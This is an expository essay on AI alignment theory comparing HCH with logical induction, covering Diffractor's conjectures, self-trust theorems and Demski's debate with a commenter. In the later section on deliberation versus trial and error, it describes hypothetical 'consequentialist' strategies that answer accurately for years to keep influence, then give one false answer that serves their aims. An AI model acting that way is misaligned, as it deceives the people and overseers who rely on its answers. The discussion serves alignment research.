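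Diffractor's second conjecture is that each kind of trader can exploit some market that is secure against the other kind. By choosing constraints at random, one of Diffractor's traders can in effect bet on more combinations of claims than an ordinary trader has time to write down. An ordinary trader, unlike one of Diffractor's, can risk more than a dollar in a day.

Nobody appears to have settled either conjecture. Demski said that bounded oracle induction satisfies the logical induction criterion, and Diffractor's theorems support this for the new kind of trader. But if the second conjecture is true, at least one of these markets fails the original criterion. Diffractor regarded only the first conjecture as critical to whether the new method is as powerful as the old one.

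### All of HCH as one moment of thought

On any given day, the market produces its answers with access to those same answers, as Hugh does. Demski therefore compares the whole of HCH to a single day of the market, or a "freeze-frame" of a logical inductor's thinking. Even if Hugh's tree contains a billion people, all their work counts as one moment in this comparison. The next moment comes after the market has received new proofs and some of the strategies that did badly have lost their influence.

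Adding levels of consultation can bring us closer to HCH, but once we reach it, another level changes nothing. Demski thinks the system could still improve at that point, since Hugh doesn't automatically know the best strategy for every question. Logical induction describes how a system that already consults itself could keep improving.

It also explains precisely why a reasoner might welcome this improvement. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) states two theorems about what a logical inductor expects of its own later probabilities. The first is that its current probability for a claim approximately equals the expected value of its later probability. If it expected its probability to rise from 0.6 to 0.8, it should already have raised that probability.

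This condition alone is a weak form of trust. A reasoner could give a claim a probability of 0.5 and expect to learn the truth tomorrow but then believe the opposite. Their expected probability for tomorrow would still be 0.5, so they would meet the condition even though they expect their later self to be completely wrong.

The other theorem rules this out. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that its later probability for a claim will be above 0.9, its current probability for the claim on that supposition is at least about 0.9. With a sharp cutoff at 0.9, this rule would fail for the claim "my later probability for this claim will be below 0.9". Supposing that the later probability will be above 0.9, the claim is false, so the reasoner should give it a probability near 0. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by making the cutoff gradual, so the reasoner can't use the later probability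 with perfect precision. Both theorems describe what happens as the days go by, but they don't specify how soon the trust becomes reliable.

HCH has no such theorem. Its definition doesn't specify whether Hugh is rational, so a proof that Hugh should trust HCH would need further assumptions about him. Demski hoped that HCH might have similar guarantees if people, through deliberation, eventually notice and correct every Dutch book that an efficient program could find in HCH's answers, but he gave no proof. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Assuming that people would correct all of these is a strong assumption, given how long a one-line error survived in Ought's Relay experiment.

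HCH has the advantage of requiring very little information about the person. Anyone who can ask Hugh questions and get his answers can define HCH without knowing how he thinks. Logical induction, by contrast, requires knowing how a reasoner's beliefs are structured and how they change. Demski wanted an amplified version of a particular human that was more than a simulation of that person thinking for longer, but he said he didn't know how to define one in this framework.

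Adding a simulation of Hugh to the market's programs would not solve this problem. The market relies on whichever programs avoid losses, and the simulation might not be among them. The market's answers could then become more accurate while reflecting less of what Hugh would have thought.

Demski didn't know whether the comparison would be useful. He was interested in a variant of iterated distillation and amplification that would approximate both the market's learning and HCH's fixed point. In such a system, the person being imitated, or at least their strategies, would have to change over time.

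### Deliberation and trial and error

A commenter on Demski's post saw a more basic difference in that HCH improves answers through deliberation, while logical induction uses trial and error. Trial and error eventually works, but it selects for whatever does well on the test, which may not be what anyone wants. Deliberation can follow the aims of the person who starts it, but nobody knows whether it will work.

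The commenter expected trial and error to favour "consequentialists", strategies that choose their answers to bring about some result in the world. Such a strategy could answer accurately for years to preserve its influence, then give a false answer to a question that mattered to its aims. The commenter thought these strategies would generally take over and could do harm a fixed number of times before the long-run guarantees applied.

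Diffractor's market shows how a strategy with little weight could have so much influence. Suppose one program has a millionth of the total weight and every other program copies the market on some claim. By day 30, the probability that the market uses coin flips is about one in nine billion. If the program proposes that the claim is true, the price rises above 0.9999. If the claim later turns out to be false, the program loses a dollar and half its remaining weight, but anyone who relied on the answer has already acted on it. Another program that predicted the claim correctly could have stopped this by betting against it, so the danger is greatest on questions that few strategies can answer.

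Demski replied that there is no sharp line between deliberation and trial and error. Someone who weighs several hypotheses and shifts their confidence towards those that predicted the evidence is learning by trial and error, but this is also part of good deliberation. A logical inductor's probability estimates also improve as it runs for longer, which is a kind of deliberation that HCH lacks.

Demski also distinguished the algorithm from the criterion. The algorithm runs huge numbers of programs without first identifying the ones it needs, and he agreed that it would be "pretty unhelpful" as a design for a real system. The criterion requires only that no efficient trader be able to exploit a reasoner's changing beliefs without limit. He regarded it as a theory of what makes deliberation rational, whatever method the reasoner uses. The commenter had suggested that a strong enough deliberator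 could suppress the selection of harmful strategies within their own thinking, and Demski thought the criterion made it possible to prove a version of this.

This is a good defence of studying logical induction, but it doesn't remove the danger that the commenter described. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after any change to its prices on a finite number of days. Their example sets every price to zero on the 23rd day. The logical induction criterion therefore permits any finite number of disastrous answers, and a single one may be enough to cause a disaster if someone acts on it.

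Learning by trial and error also requires finding out which answers were right. In mathematics, the theorem prover can check answers, so a market could learn from questions about the lemmas in Hugh's conjecture. Enlightened judgments can't be checked this way, so the market could learn about them only from related claims that somebody eventually checks.
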